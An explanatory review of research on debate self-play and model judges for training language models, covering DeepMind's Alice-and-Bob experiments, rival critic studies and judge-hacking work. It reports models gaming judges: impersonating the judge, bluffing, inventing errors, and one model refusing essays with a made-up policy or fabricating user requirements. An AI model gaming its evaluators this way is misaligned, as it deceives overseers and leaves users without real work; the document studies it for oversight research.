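Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested training by debate self-play in August 2026. Their model, which was comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both Alice, who solves a mathematics problem, and Bob, who argues that her answer is wrong. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed frozen. The judge solved 66.7% of the test problems on its own. Alice's accuracy started slightly below that and soon rose above it.

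The problems came from a private collection similar to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. The team used half of them for training and half for testing. A round of debate training has four steps:

1. Alice reasons privately, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. Bob reads the solution, reasons privately, and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
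3. The judge votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of votes she wins, *r*, and Bob's is 1 − *r*.
4. Training updates the shared model on a single turn, either Alice's or Bob's, chosen at random.

To train the model for Bob's turn, the team has it write one solution and then several critiques of it, and the judge votes on each critique. All the critiques concern the same solution, so differences in their rewards come from the critiques or from noise in the votes. For Alice's turn, the model writes several solutions to one problem, and each solution gets one new critique. Each role gets about half of every batch. The team cut the learning rate to a quarter of its single-player value to keep training stable, so debate took longer to reach its best results.

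Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two other kinds of training. In one, the judge voted on Alice's solution without hearing from Bob. In the other, a program gave Alice 1 point if her answer matched the correct one and 0 if it didn't. Debate isn't needed when a program can score answers this way, but they used this run to estimate how good the model could become with an accurate reward.

### Nearly half of the gap

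| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no opponent | 72.6% |
| Judge, after debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Before rounding, the share of the gap that debate recovered is

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

The gain is only about two percentage points, and its exact size is uncertain. The figures pool three runs without an opponent and four debate runs, which differed in word limit or in Bob's instructions. There was only one run with correct answers. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge this is overconfident, because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. If debate's true peak were 73.7%, the lower end of its 95% interval, and the other two figures were exact, debate would have recovered 23% of the gap.

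The larger difference came after the peak. Without an opponent, Alice's accuracy fell as training continued, even though her reward kept rising. With debate, her accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed near its best. A developer can find a temporary peak only by checking answers, so on tasks where nobody can check them, stable accuracy matters more than a two-point gain in peak accuracy.

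### Measuring how well the judge judges

To detect judge hacking, the team tracked the *Matthews correlation coefficient* between the judge's verdicts and the truth. It is 1 when every verdict is right, 0 when the verdicts carry no information about correctness, and −1 when every verdict is wrong. The formula uses four counts:

MCC = (*TP* · *TN* − *FP* · *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

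*TP* is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, and *FN* the number it rejects. *FP* is the number of wrong answers the judge accepts, and *TN* the number it rejects.

Suppose Alice gives 70 correct answers and 30 wrong ones. A judge who accepts 60 of the correct answers and 10 of the wrong ones gives 80 right verdicts, and the MCC is 0.52. After some hacking, the judge accepts 69 of the correct answers and 27 of the wrong ones. It still gives 72 right verdicts because most answers are correct, but the MCC drops to 0.20. Alice's mathematics has not changed, but the judge now accepts 96% of her answers, up from 70%.

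The MCC fell steadily when Alice had no opponent and held up much longer under debate. The transcripts show some of the reasons. Without an opponent, Alice learned to insert commentary that posed as the judge's or Bob's. She did this about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training, and nearly 100% of the time by 60%. She also adopted an authoritative tone, skipped steps and declared problems flawed. The judge's weights never changed, but its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Under debate, Alice didn't learn to impersonate the others, although she still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed.

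These tricks spread easily to new problems. When the team trained on only a fifth of the problems, the model rewarded for correct answers did much better on the training problems than on new ones. The model rewarded by the judge had a smaller gap in reward between training problems and new ones. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weak points may be much the same on every problem, whereas mathematical skill is more specific. If so, a model could learn a trick from a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool and then use it on all the others.

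### Checking for cycles

A steady win rate in self-play can mean that both sides are improving, that neither is, or that they are cycling through strategies. So the team matched each saved version of Alice against versions of Bob from 5% of the training run earlier and 5% later.

Bob improved for about the first quarter of training. Alice improved for about the first 40%, with later versions of her doing better against the same Bob. After that, neither side improved consistently. The team saw no clear cycling, in which new versions would have kept beating their neighbours while overall skill stayed the same. But the match-ups covered only neighbouring versions, so they can't show whether a new critic trained only against the final Alice would find a weakness, as Wang and colleagues' adversary did with KataGo.

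Bob may have plateaued early because he had reached the limit of his mathematical ability. To test this, the team froze Alice and trained Bob using the correct answers. He learned to classify her solutions well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. So it was easier for Bob to learn to recognise a wrong answer than to convince the judge of it. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy, or that it tended to stick to its first assessment.

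The judge's task was also harder than in the theory of debate, where exposing one false step is enough to win. This judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a solution with a flawed step can still end in the right number. After spotting a flaw, the judge can no longer rely on Alice's reasoning and may have to solve the problem itself.

### The last word and the word limit

Bob has a *last-mover advantage*. He reads Alice's solution before choosing his attack, while she has to write a solution that will withstand any attack he might choose. In the basic game, she also cannot reply to his attack.

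In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer, and he soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. A word limit restored the balance by restricting what Bob could show the judge, though not how long he could reason in private. If he exceeded it, he lost reward in proportion to the excess. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all gave similar accuracy, but at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking by default unless some rule restrains the players.

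On a task without an answer key, a developer couldn't choose the limit by watching accuracy. They could still detect a severe imbalance from the rewards alone, because the critic would be winning nearly every debate. A critic that wins a plausible share of debates dishonestly would be harder to notice.

Giving Alice a rebuttal is another way to restore balance. It made no difference with the standard judge, whose performance was already holding up. The team then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. Bob's bluffs easily swayed this judge, and its MCC fell faster than the standard judge's. With a rebuttal, its verdicts held up better, and Alice's accuracy came close to what she had reached with the standard judge and no rebuttal. The weakened judge did worst when Alice had no opponent.

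Alice's rebuttals were not impressive. She used bold type and capital letters, and accused Bob of misconduct. Even so, the judge focused more on the mathematics than it had after Bob's critique alone. The experiment doesn't show whether this was because the rebuttals contained useful information or because Bob no longer spoke last. Elasky and colleagues, who trained no debaters, found that removing the rebuttals had no measurable effect on their judges. Rebuttals may matter only once a critic has learned to exploit its position, or only when the judge is very weak.

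### Instructions to mislead

The team also tested whether the reward could overcome bad instructions. They told Alice to give a wrong final answer, and at first she did, sometimes with obvious leaps in her reasoning. As training went on, she ignored the instruction and solved the problems, and her peak accuracy nearly matched that of an Alice with normal instructions. The same happened without an opponent, although debate again led to a higher peak and a steadier judge. Alice probably came to ignore the instruction because solving a problem is an easier way to win votes than defending an answer known to be wrong.

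When the team told Bob to lead the weakened judge to the wrong conclusion, training didn't correct him in the same way. He invented arithmetic errors throughout training, and the judge believed him. Alice's accuracy still rose about as much as it did with an ordinary Bob. Kenton and colleagues call these instructions a relatively mild test. They have not tried debate on a model that learned to mislead in earlier training, and such a habit might be harder to remove than an instruction.

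Several other ideas failed to reduce hacking. In one, the judge chose the better of two solutions by Alice, which was meant to let a correct solution expose the faults of a wrong one. Alice hacked this judge faster than the judge in the ordinary setting without an opponent, because the comparing judge's preferences depended on more than correctness. This was a preliminary run with no separate test problems. SPPO and related methods also learn from comparisons between finished answers, so they may face the same danger. In another attempt, Alice had to write short numbered steps, and her accuracy peaked at a lower level and then fell faster.

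In preliminary debates, training against frozen critics did no better than training without an opponent. Kenton and colleagues concluded that Bob has to train alongside Alice. However, *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) found signs that an untrained critic may be enough.

All these results come from competition mathematics, where each problem has one correct answer. The team expects judges to find persuasive or flattering arguments harder to resist when answers are less clearly right or wrong. The judge and the debaters also came from the same family of models, so the gap in ability between them may differ from the gap between a person and a much more capable system.

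### A critic that condemned everything

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time, and their judge did much worse. Their debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, and the judge was the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They used the harder problems from MATH, a standard collection of competition questions. In the short version of the game, the proposer gave a solution and the critic replied. The long version added a rebuttal from the proposer and a final statement from the critic.

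With the Llama judge, both versions produced more accurate proposals than training without an opponent, but less accurate ones than training on the correct answers. With Qwen3-30B itself as the judge, the methods did about equally well, probably because this judge could already tell nearly all correct solutions from wrong ones.

In the long version with the Llama judge, the share of correct verdicts dropped sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every proposal, correct or not, in harsh, emotional language. It often agreed with the proposer at first, then reversed itself in the final statement, when the proposer could no longer reply. The critic developed the same behavior with the stronger judge, but more slowly and with less effect.

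Wells and colleagues blame two of their rules. The critic gains only when the judge rejects the proposal, and the critic speaks last. They suggest penalising the critic whenever the proposer can show that a criticism is baseless, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time. They don't know whether these fixes would last or whether subtler tricks would replace the old ones. Their published results come from one random seed, and they put more effort into the instructions for debate than into those for the comparison without an opponent. Carro and colleagues, summarising both projects, call preventing judge exploitation an open challenge.

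| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-30B |
| Main judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Length of a critique | At most 50 to 150 words | At most 768 tokens |
| Final speaker | Bob, or Alice in the version with a rebuttal | The critic |
| Accuracy of solutions | Rose, then held steady | Rose |
| Judge | Largely held up | Rejected more and more correct solutions |

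Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the problems used. Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the MATH questions, so Wells and colleagues capped the length of its reasoning to leave room for improvement. When most solutions are correct, a critic has few real mistakes to report and can win only by inventing some. In the DeepMind experiment, about a quarter of Alice's answers were still wrong at her peak, so honest criticism could win more often.

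The length limits may have mattered too. Bob could reason in private without limit but had at most 150 words to persuade the judge. The Qwen critic was limited to 768 tokens, or roughly 550 English words, for its private reasoning and the same for each statement. It therefore had less room than Bob to look for a real flaw and more room for rhetoric. In the DeepMind team's preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob soon won almost every debate, which supports the point about rhetoric. The two experiments don't show how much the difficulty of the problems or the cap on private reasoning contributed.

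The critics behaved similarly. Bob also stopped conceding that correct solutions were correct, and bluffed freely once the judge was weak enough to believe it. The standard Gemini judge usually rejected Bob's objections, while the Llama judge accepted them.

The two experiments also suggest that whether an extra round helps depends on who speaks last. In the DeepMind version, Alice's rebuttal came last and made a weak judge more reliable. In the long version of the Qwen game, the proposer also had a rebuttal, but the critic then spoke again and used that turn to reverse its position.

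### Better answers from a worse judge

Although its judge got worse, the proposer kept improving because training depends on the difference between the rewards for correct and wrong answers. This difference can remain even when most verdicts are mistaken.

Let *a* be the chance that the judge accepts a correct answer and *b* the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If the proposer is correct with probability *p*, its average reward is

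*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

Raising *p* by one percentage point raises this average by (*a* − *b*)/100. The proposer therefore gains by being right more often whenever *a* is greater than *b*, however small both are. Wells and colleagues make this explicit in training by measuring each solution's reward against the average for eight attempts at the same problem. If the critic lowers all eight rewards by the same amount, nothing changes for the proposer.

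The following numbers are invented. In each column, 80% of the answers are correct.

| | Before training | Critic fools the judge | Proposer fools the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted (*a*) | 90% | 30% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted (*b*) | 30% | 5% | 95% |
| Right verdicts | 86% | 43% | 79% |
| Advantage of a correct answer (*a* − *b*) | 60 points | 25 points | 3 points |

A correct answer is still six times as likely as a wrong one to earn a reward when the critic fools the judge, even though most verdicts are then wrong. When the proposer fools the judge, most verdicts are right, but being correct gains the proposer only three points. A slightly more persuasive style could easily gain it more than that, and training would then favour style over mathematics, as happened with Alice when she had no opponent.

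Elasky and colleagues argue that accepting a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward. In their experiments with untrained debaters, whenever debate helped, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct answers it rejected stayed about the same.

Some wrongful rejections are tolerable, but too many are not. In the example, the proposer's advantage shrinks from 60 points to 25, so the proposer learns less from the same amount of training, and noise in the verdicts matters more.

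Training can also go wrong because some correct solutions may be easier for a critic to discredit than some wrong ones. Suppose that, after hearing the critic, the judge accepts an unfamiliar but correct proof 10% of the time and a familiar but wrong one 20% of the time. On that problem, the proposer gets more reward on average by giving the wrong proof.

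## How much does the opponent contribute?

Debate training gives the judge more to read, adds a critique from another standpoint, and makes the critic improve along with the solver. Any of these could explain why debate training at Google DeepMind beat training without an opponent. The method is self-play only if the critic improves with the solver, and this is also the hardest part to keep stable. If a fixed critic works just as well, a developer has little reason to train the critic alongside the solver.

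| Possible source of the benefit | Comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| More text or computation | One speaker with as much text as a debate, against one speaker with less |
| A critique from another standpoint | A fixed critic, against one speaker with the same amount of text |
| An opponent that improves in step | A critic that trains with the proposer, against the same critic frozen at the start |

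### Selecting instead of training

Gould, Martin and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment estimated the value of a better critic without training one. They applied best-of-N, which draws *N* outputs and keeps the highest-scoring one, to both the proposer and the critic. Suppose the proposer has two possible answers and the critic has two critiques of each. The table gives the judge's probability that the answer is right after reading each critique.

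| | Critique 1 | Critique 2 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A (correct) | 70% | 60% | 65% | 60% |
| Answer B (wrong) | 90% | 50% | 70% | 50% |

If the critic picks critiques at random, the wrong answer, B, leads the correct answer, A, by 70% to 65%, so a proposer that maximizes its chance of winning gives B. If the critic always picks the more damaging critique, A leads by 60% to 50%, and the proposer switches to A.

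The actual procedure is less extreme. Each player draws *n* outputs from its pool of *N*, with repeats allowed, and keeps the best. The output ranked *r*, counting from the worst, then has a probability of

(*r*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ

With two draws from a pool of two critiques, the critic uses the more damaging one three-quarters of the time. A then scores 62.5% and B scores 60%. The proposer also keeps the better of two draws, so it gives A three-quarters of the time. Against the random critic, it would give A only a quarter of the time.

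The 28 real questions were programming problems, visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each proof. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved each one some of the time, but none more than about 60% of the time. For each question, Sonnet wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which cost about $500. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged each exchange with a single word, and the team used the probability it gave to "yes" as the score.

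Selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on the puzzles. It lowered accuracy on the programming problems, even as the judge accepted more solutions. Adding a critic reversed that fall and also helped on the proofs. A rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs. Selecting the most damaging critiques barely changed accuracy on any of the three kinds of problem. The team found the same pattern with other debaters and judges, and on 30 questions picked at random from those Sonnet sometimes solved.

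To check whether debate helped only by using more text, the team let Sonnet reason before writing a solution, for as long as the longest critique and rebuttal combined. Debate still did better on code and puzzles, but not on proofs, where the extra reasoning helped more. This controls for computation more than for what the judge reads, since the extra text went into producing the solution.

### Why a better critic made so little difference

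Despite the averages, selecting critiques did help on five of the ten programming problems, because the best critiques contained a specific input on which the program failed. In one problem, a walker starts at the centre of a tree with *N* arms of *M* points each and moves at random. The program has to compute the average number of steps until the walker has visited every point. One wrong solution used the formula *NM*(*NM* + *N* − 1), which fits the example given in the problem.

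A weak critique tested the formula on two arms of one point each, wrongly concluded that it worked, and left the judge 59% sure that the program was right. A stronger critique of the same case correctly noted that the formula gives 6 and gave the true value as 4, and the judge's confidence dropped to zero. The true value is 5, so the stronger critique also had an arithmetic error, but it was right that the formula fails. On another problem, even the best critic could not find a failing input, and selecting critiques lowered accuracy.

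A follow-up analysis of the Arcadia Alignment data separated two uses of extra critiques. Averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques greatly improved accuracy. Using the same critiques to find the most damaging one added little, except on code with rebuttals. Much of the critic's value therefore seems to come from averaging out the judge's errors rather than from putting pressure on the proposer.

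The method would miss a small benefit. With ten draws from a pool of 50, the top critique gets 18% of the weight instead of 2%, so the results depend on fewer texts and are noisier. The critic also had to write without reasoning privately first. It often announced several flaws and then withdrew them, which made the judge suspicious when it did find a real one. More importantly, best-of-N can only choose among things the model already writes, so it can't produce a habit that spreads from one question to the next, as impersonating the judge did when DeepMind's Alice trained without an opponent.

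### One critique, and a judge who checks it

Elasky and colleagues tested critics that were free to agree with the proposer. They measured the judge by *macro-F1*, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. For each of the two labels,

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

where *TP* counts the solutions that rightly get the label, *FP* those that wrongly get it, and *FN* those that should have had it. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. If a proposer is right 60.8% of the time, a judge who accepts everything has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 37.8%, because it never recognises a wrong solution.

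On programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, debate beat open consultancy by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of debaters and judge. In the other two it made no measurable difference. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), an update from June, adds three pairings on mathematics. Its scores show what each part of the debate contributed:

| Debaters / judge | Solution only | Solution and its defence | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
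|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Puzzles: Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Code: Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code: gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code: Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Mathematics: Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Mathematics: gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
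| Mathematics: Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

More text from the proposer did not help the judge overall, and in mathematics it lowered the judge's score by 7 to 11 points. A single critique raised the score by 7 to 19 points in four pairings and changed it by less than three in the rest. The remaining speeches added at most two points. Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight pairings as successes because they compare full debate with full consultancy. With gpt-oss on mathematics, though, debate only made up for the harm done by the proposer's defence, since the judge did equally well when shown only the solution.

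They also tested whether a second speaker would help without criticising the first. Two consultants independently solved the same programming problem, and each defended its own solution. Compared with using one consultant, the score rose by 2.1 points for the larger Qwen pairing, which could be chance, and fell by 5.6 points for the smaller one.

Three of the original five pairings gained, and they met two conditions that the other two pairings didn't. The critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was with the solution alone, and the judge tested the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In the pairings that gained, judges did their own checking in 91% to 100% of the correct verdicts that the team reviewed after a debate. For the gpt-oss judge, the figure was 31% after a debate, compared with 82% after a consultancy. With only five pairings, none of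 which met just one condition, the data can't show which condition matters more.

The gap in ability between the debaters and the judge also affects the size of the gain. When the team gave the larger Qwen debaters a judge of their own size, debate's advantage on code fell from 14 points to about 3, because the stronger judge needed less help. Giving the original judge simpler instructions cut the advantage to 7.3 points.

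The June update casts some doubt on how much the judge checks the critic. On code, the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall, the share of cases it identifies, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Critics make more mistakes on hard questions, which explains part of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues suspect the judge often just adopts the critic's opinion.

The judge can do well by copying this critic only because the critic is allowed to agree with a solution. DeepMind's Bob learned to object to nearly everything, so a judge who copied him would reject nearly every solution. One reader of the update objected that the format "just sounds like a scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate, and Elasky and colleagues accept that it isn't adversarial. Their results are good evidence for asking a second model to check an answer, but they provide little evidence about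 making that model an opponent.

### A small test of competition itself

Kim (2026), in *Does the Competitive Component of Adversarial Self-Play Improve Legal Reasoning?*, compared training with and without competition. A model drafts a legal argument, and a frozen copy of the model, updated periodically, attacks it. The model earns extra reward if its argument survives the attack. A program checks both sides' citations, so neither can win by inventing a precedent. Kim trained the comparison model the same way, but without the adversary or the extra reward.

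A separate judge model then compared unlabeled arguments from the two versions. The competitive version won 28 times, lost 29 times and tied 9 times, a win rate of 49%. When Kim repeated the comparison after training with a stronger adversary, updated every round, each version won 32 times and they tied twice.

In an earlier test on 18 cases, the competitive version's arguments seemed to hold up about 29% better under attack. But with 29 cases, the two versions tied on 28, and the competitive one was very slightly behind overall.

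Kim rightly calls the study underpowered. With 57 decided comparisons, a 49% win rate has a 95% margin of error of about 13 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 36% to 62%. A study would need nearly 800 comparisons to have a good chance of detecting a true rate of 55%.

The survival reward was also faulty. It measured how far the model's citations overlapped with those in a reference answer, and how much of that overlap remained after the attack. A good opposing lawyer cites different law, so the attack hardly affected the score, and the reward mostly measured how many of the reference citations the model had found. If so, the competitive version involved little real competition for at least part of the work, and one would expect a tie. The study shows how easily a small sample or a faulty reward can mislead, but it is weak evidence against competition.

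### Would a frozen critic be enough?

In DeepMind's preliminary runs, by contrast, frozen critics did no better than no opponent. Kenton and colleagues give no figures for these runs, so this finding is harder to weigh than the main results.

The conflict with Arcadia Alignment's finding may be smaller than it looks. Debate raised Alice's peak accuracy by only about two points, and an experiment on 28 questions could easily miss an effect of that size. The frozen critics, which were existing models that the team used through an API, may also have been no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions. If so, Elasky and colleagues' condition predicts that they wouldn't help.

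The amount of optimisation is probably the main reason. Adding a frozen critic to a frozen judge produces a more complicated grader, but still a fixed one. Choosing the best of ten or twenty solutions puts little pressure on such a grader, while a long training run gives the proposer time to learn which errors the critic never mentions. In Go, an adversary trained against a frozen copy of the program KataGo learned to beat it by exploiting its mistakes. In the Arcadia Alignment experiment, some of the accuracy curves with a critic were starting to bend downwards at the highest levels of selection. The team suggests that a better critic may become useful only once the proposer has begun to exploit the ordinary one.

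Because Alice and Bob shared one set of weights, Bob's practice at finding errors may have made Alice better at mathematics, regardless of whether it made Bob a stronger opponent. It could also have held her back. Kenton and colleagues warn that the two roles may interfere with each other's learning. A clean test would put Bob in a separate network and train Alice for the same number of updates in two runs, one against a frozen Bob and one against a Bob that keeps learning, though separate networks would double the memory required.

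### Partners that improve together

Two models can also improve together without competing. In *The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Meta and Johns Hopkins University trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to cooperate. One answers users. The other, the adviser, checks whether the answer is unsafe or needlessly refuses a harmless request. If it finds either problem, it suggests how to revise the answer.

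A response earns the answering model 1 point if it is neither unsafe nor a needless refusal, and 0 otherwise. The adviser's main reward is the improvement:

adviser's reward = score after revision − score before revision

Suppose a user asks how to steal someone's heart, and the model refuses because the question mentions stealing. If the adviser's feedback leads the model to a helpful answer, the score rises from 0 to 1 and the adviser earns 1. The adviser earns nothing if the revision is no better. This reward counts only if the adviser also labelled the first response correctly.

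| | Unsafe responses to attacks | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No training, no adviser | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| No training, with adviser | 13.4% | 12.7% |
| Answering model trains alone | 12.2% | 8.6% |
| Only the adviser trains | 5.1% | 14.2% |
| Both train together | 3.7% | 7.6% |

Training both gave the best results on both measures, so at least some of the benefit of improving together doesn't depend on opposition. The content of the advice also mattered. When Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a standard sentence based on the correct label, the model still refused 16.6% of harmless requests. Telling the model that a refusal was a mistake, without giving a reason, was often not enough to change it.

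The experiment did not train the answering model with a frozen adviser or include a competitive version, the two comparisons that would be most relevant to debate. A language model also supplied the labels behind the reward, and neither partner had an incentive to expose that model's mistakes, because both gained when it rated a bad response highly. Disagreement Resolution, in which two models try to agree, has the same weakness, as do the cooperating debaters in Lechner and colleagues' theory.

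Elasky and colleagues propose combining competition with a shared penalty. Their proposer and critic would compete for reward when they disagree and get nothing when they agree, unless they agree on a wrong answer, in which case both would lose reward. The penalty would discourage shared mistakes, but only those that someone can detect.

### When the judge falls further behind

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes as the supervised system pulls ahead of its supervisor. They used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If the supervisor's rating in a game is *E*ₛ and the other side's is *E*ₒ, the supervisor's chance of winning is

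1 / (1 + 10^((*E*ₒ − *E*ₛ)/400))

A supervisor with the same rating as its opponent wins 50% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time. The study rated language models on both sides of four games, then compared these ratings with the models' general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena scores. It also considered supervision in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every stage has to succeed, so if three stages each have a 90% chance of success, the whole process succeeds 73% of the time.

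For a gap of 400 points in general ability, and with the best number of stages, their fitted curves predict these rates of success:

| Game | Supervisor succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate, where the judge has to find the true side | 51.7% |
| Mafia, where villagers have to find a hidden killer | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor that a model has hidden in code | 10.0% |
| Role-play in which an AI tries to escape its monitor | 9.4% |

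Debate's lead means little, because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time in debate and almost never in the other games. All four rates fall further as the supervised system gets stronger, and debate's levels off near 50%.

The ratings behind these predictions give more support for having an opponent. On three of four sets of questions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at defeating the judge. Engels and colleagues expected this in a game between adversaries, because a more capable liar also faces a more capable critic. In the game where a model hid backdoors in code with nobody arguing against it, the model's rating rose faster with ability than the inspector's.

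These debaters followed instructions and never trained on the judge's verdicts, so their ratings might not stay flat after such training. The margin for error would be small, because if a judge is right 51.7% of the time, whichever side is true, a true answer wins only 3.4 percentage points more often than a false one.

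## How is self-play used on tasks with no checkable answer?

The main experiments on training by debate used questions with known answers. Without those answers, researchers could not have seen that the accuracy of DeepMind's Alice model was falling when it trained without an opponent. Essays, summaries and research plans have no answer key, so a developer who trains a model to write them must use an inexact reward and has no measurement to show when that reward stops working.

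Many different essays on one subject can be good. A summary can be accurate but leave out the main finding, or complete but unreadable, and how much each fault matters depends on the reader. Nobody can fully assess a research plan until someone carries it out. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, surveyed research on self-play for language models and found it concentrated in areas such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. Preference games cover open-ended tasks, but they count whichever answer the preference model ranks higher as the better one.

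### A high score for refusing to write

A high score from a model judge can be badly misleading, even if that judge took no part in the training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, to get high scores from a model judge. There was no opponent, so this was not self-play. The trained model scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. OpenAI's much stronger o3 scored 92.4%, and Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2%.

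The model earned this score by learning to refuse requests, not by writing better. When one user asked for at least 350 words on the habits a person should change to become successful, the model replied that platform policy forbade it to write essays. It then added an end-of-response marker, a note praising the refusal as correct, and an invented policy that banned exactly this request. Liu and colleagues inspected 100 outputs by hand and found the same strategy throughout.

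The experiment was designed to catch reward hacking. A large model, gpt-oss-120b, was the reference judge and scored answers from 0 to 9. Smaller judges learned to imitate its scores. Some of them gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. Llama was trained on the smaller judges' scores.

With the judges that scored immediately, the training reward rose to the maximum while the reference judge's scores eventually fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall. With the judges that reasoned before scoring, both rose, slowly at first and then steeply after 700 to 1,000 training steps. A developer who saw only those two curves would have concluded that reasoning judges had solved the problem. The steep rise probably began when Llama learned a trick that also worked on the reference judge. Rewriting the reference judge's instructions to target the trick did not help.

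In a second version, the judge compared pairs of answers. This time Llama learned to claim that the user had set extra requirements, which its own answer met and the rival's did not. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as genuine. Llama scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on Arena-Hard's difficult general requests, almost level with o3.

Testing a judge on a fixed set of examples would not have predicted any of this. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the reference judge, the best reasoning judge scored 89.3 and a larger judge that scored immediately reached 87.8, yet training against them went very differently. The trick is not inevitable, since two other small models trained the same way did not reach such high scores. Reading a few of the "essays" would have been enough to catch it, because they were refusals.

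### Written criteria

A judge can answer several narrow questions about a text instead of one broad question about its quality. *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of judge in self-play with three copies of a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The *challenger* sets tasks and the *solver* carries them out, and both learn. The third copy, the judge, is frozen.

1. The challenger reads a Wikipedia article, searches for related material and writes a task. It may ask for a long answer to a question, a summary, a plan or a piece of formal writing.
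2. The judge reads the source material and writes three to five criteria for a good answer.
3. The solver sees only the task. It searches for information and writes eight answers.
4. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met. An answer's score is the share of criteria it meets.
5. The solver learns to raise its score, and the challenger learns to set tasks of middling difficulty. The two take turns to train.

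The challenger's reward for difficulty is 1 − |2*g* − 1|, where *g* is the solver's average score on the task. The reward is 1 when the solver meets half the criteria on average, 0.4 when it meets 80%, and 0 when it meets all or none.

One SCOPE task was about a businessman's plan for a basketball arena, and a criterion required the answer to mention that he had bought a team for $125,000 in 2003. The judge is given this detail, while the solver has to find it. In the debates about hidden stories, only the debaters had the text. SCOPE instead gives the extra information to the judge, which makes a weak judge more useful but works only when the criteria can come from a source.

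The challenger drifted towards generic tasks that ignored the article and weren't useful, but still earned it a reward because the solver received middling scores on them. Kwan and colleagues therefore added two quality checks, which the judge applies before a task earns any reward for difficulty. The task has to name its subjects clearly enough for the solver to find them, and it has to relate to the article. The solver could also raise its marks by writing longer answers, because the judge tended to favour them. A penalty on answers longer than 1,024 tokens countered this.

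| Qwen3-8B | Average score on eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Before training | 37.7 |
| After three rounds | 43.1 |
| After three rounds, without the quality checks | 37.4 |
| After three rounds, without the length penalty | 32.8 |

All three versions of the training had similar results for the first two rounds. The damage appeared only in the third round, so a trial of only two rounds would have missed it.

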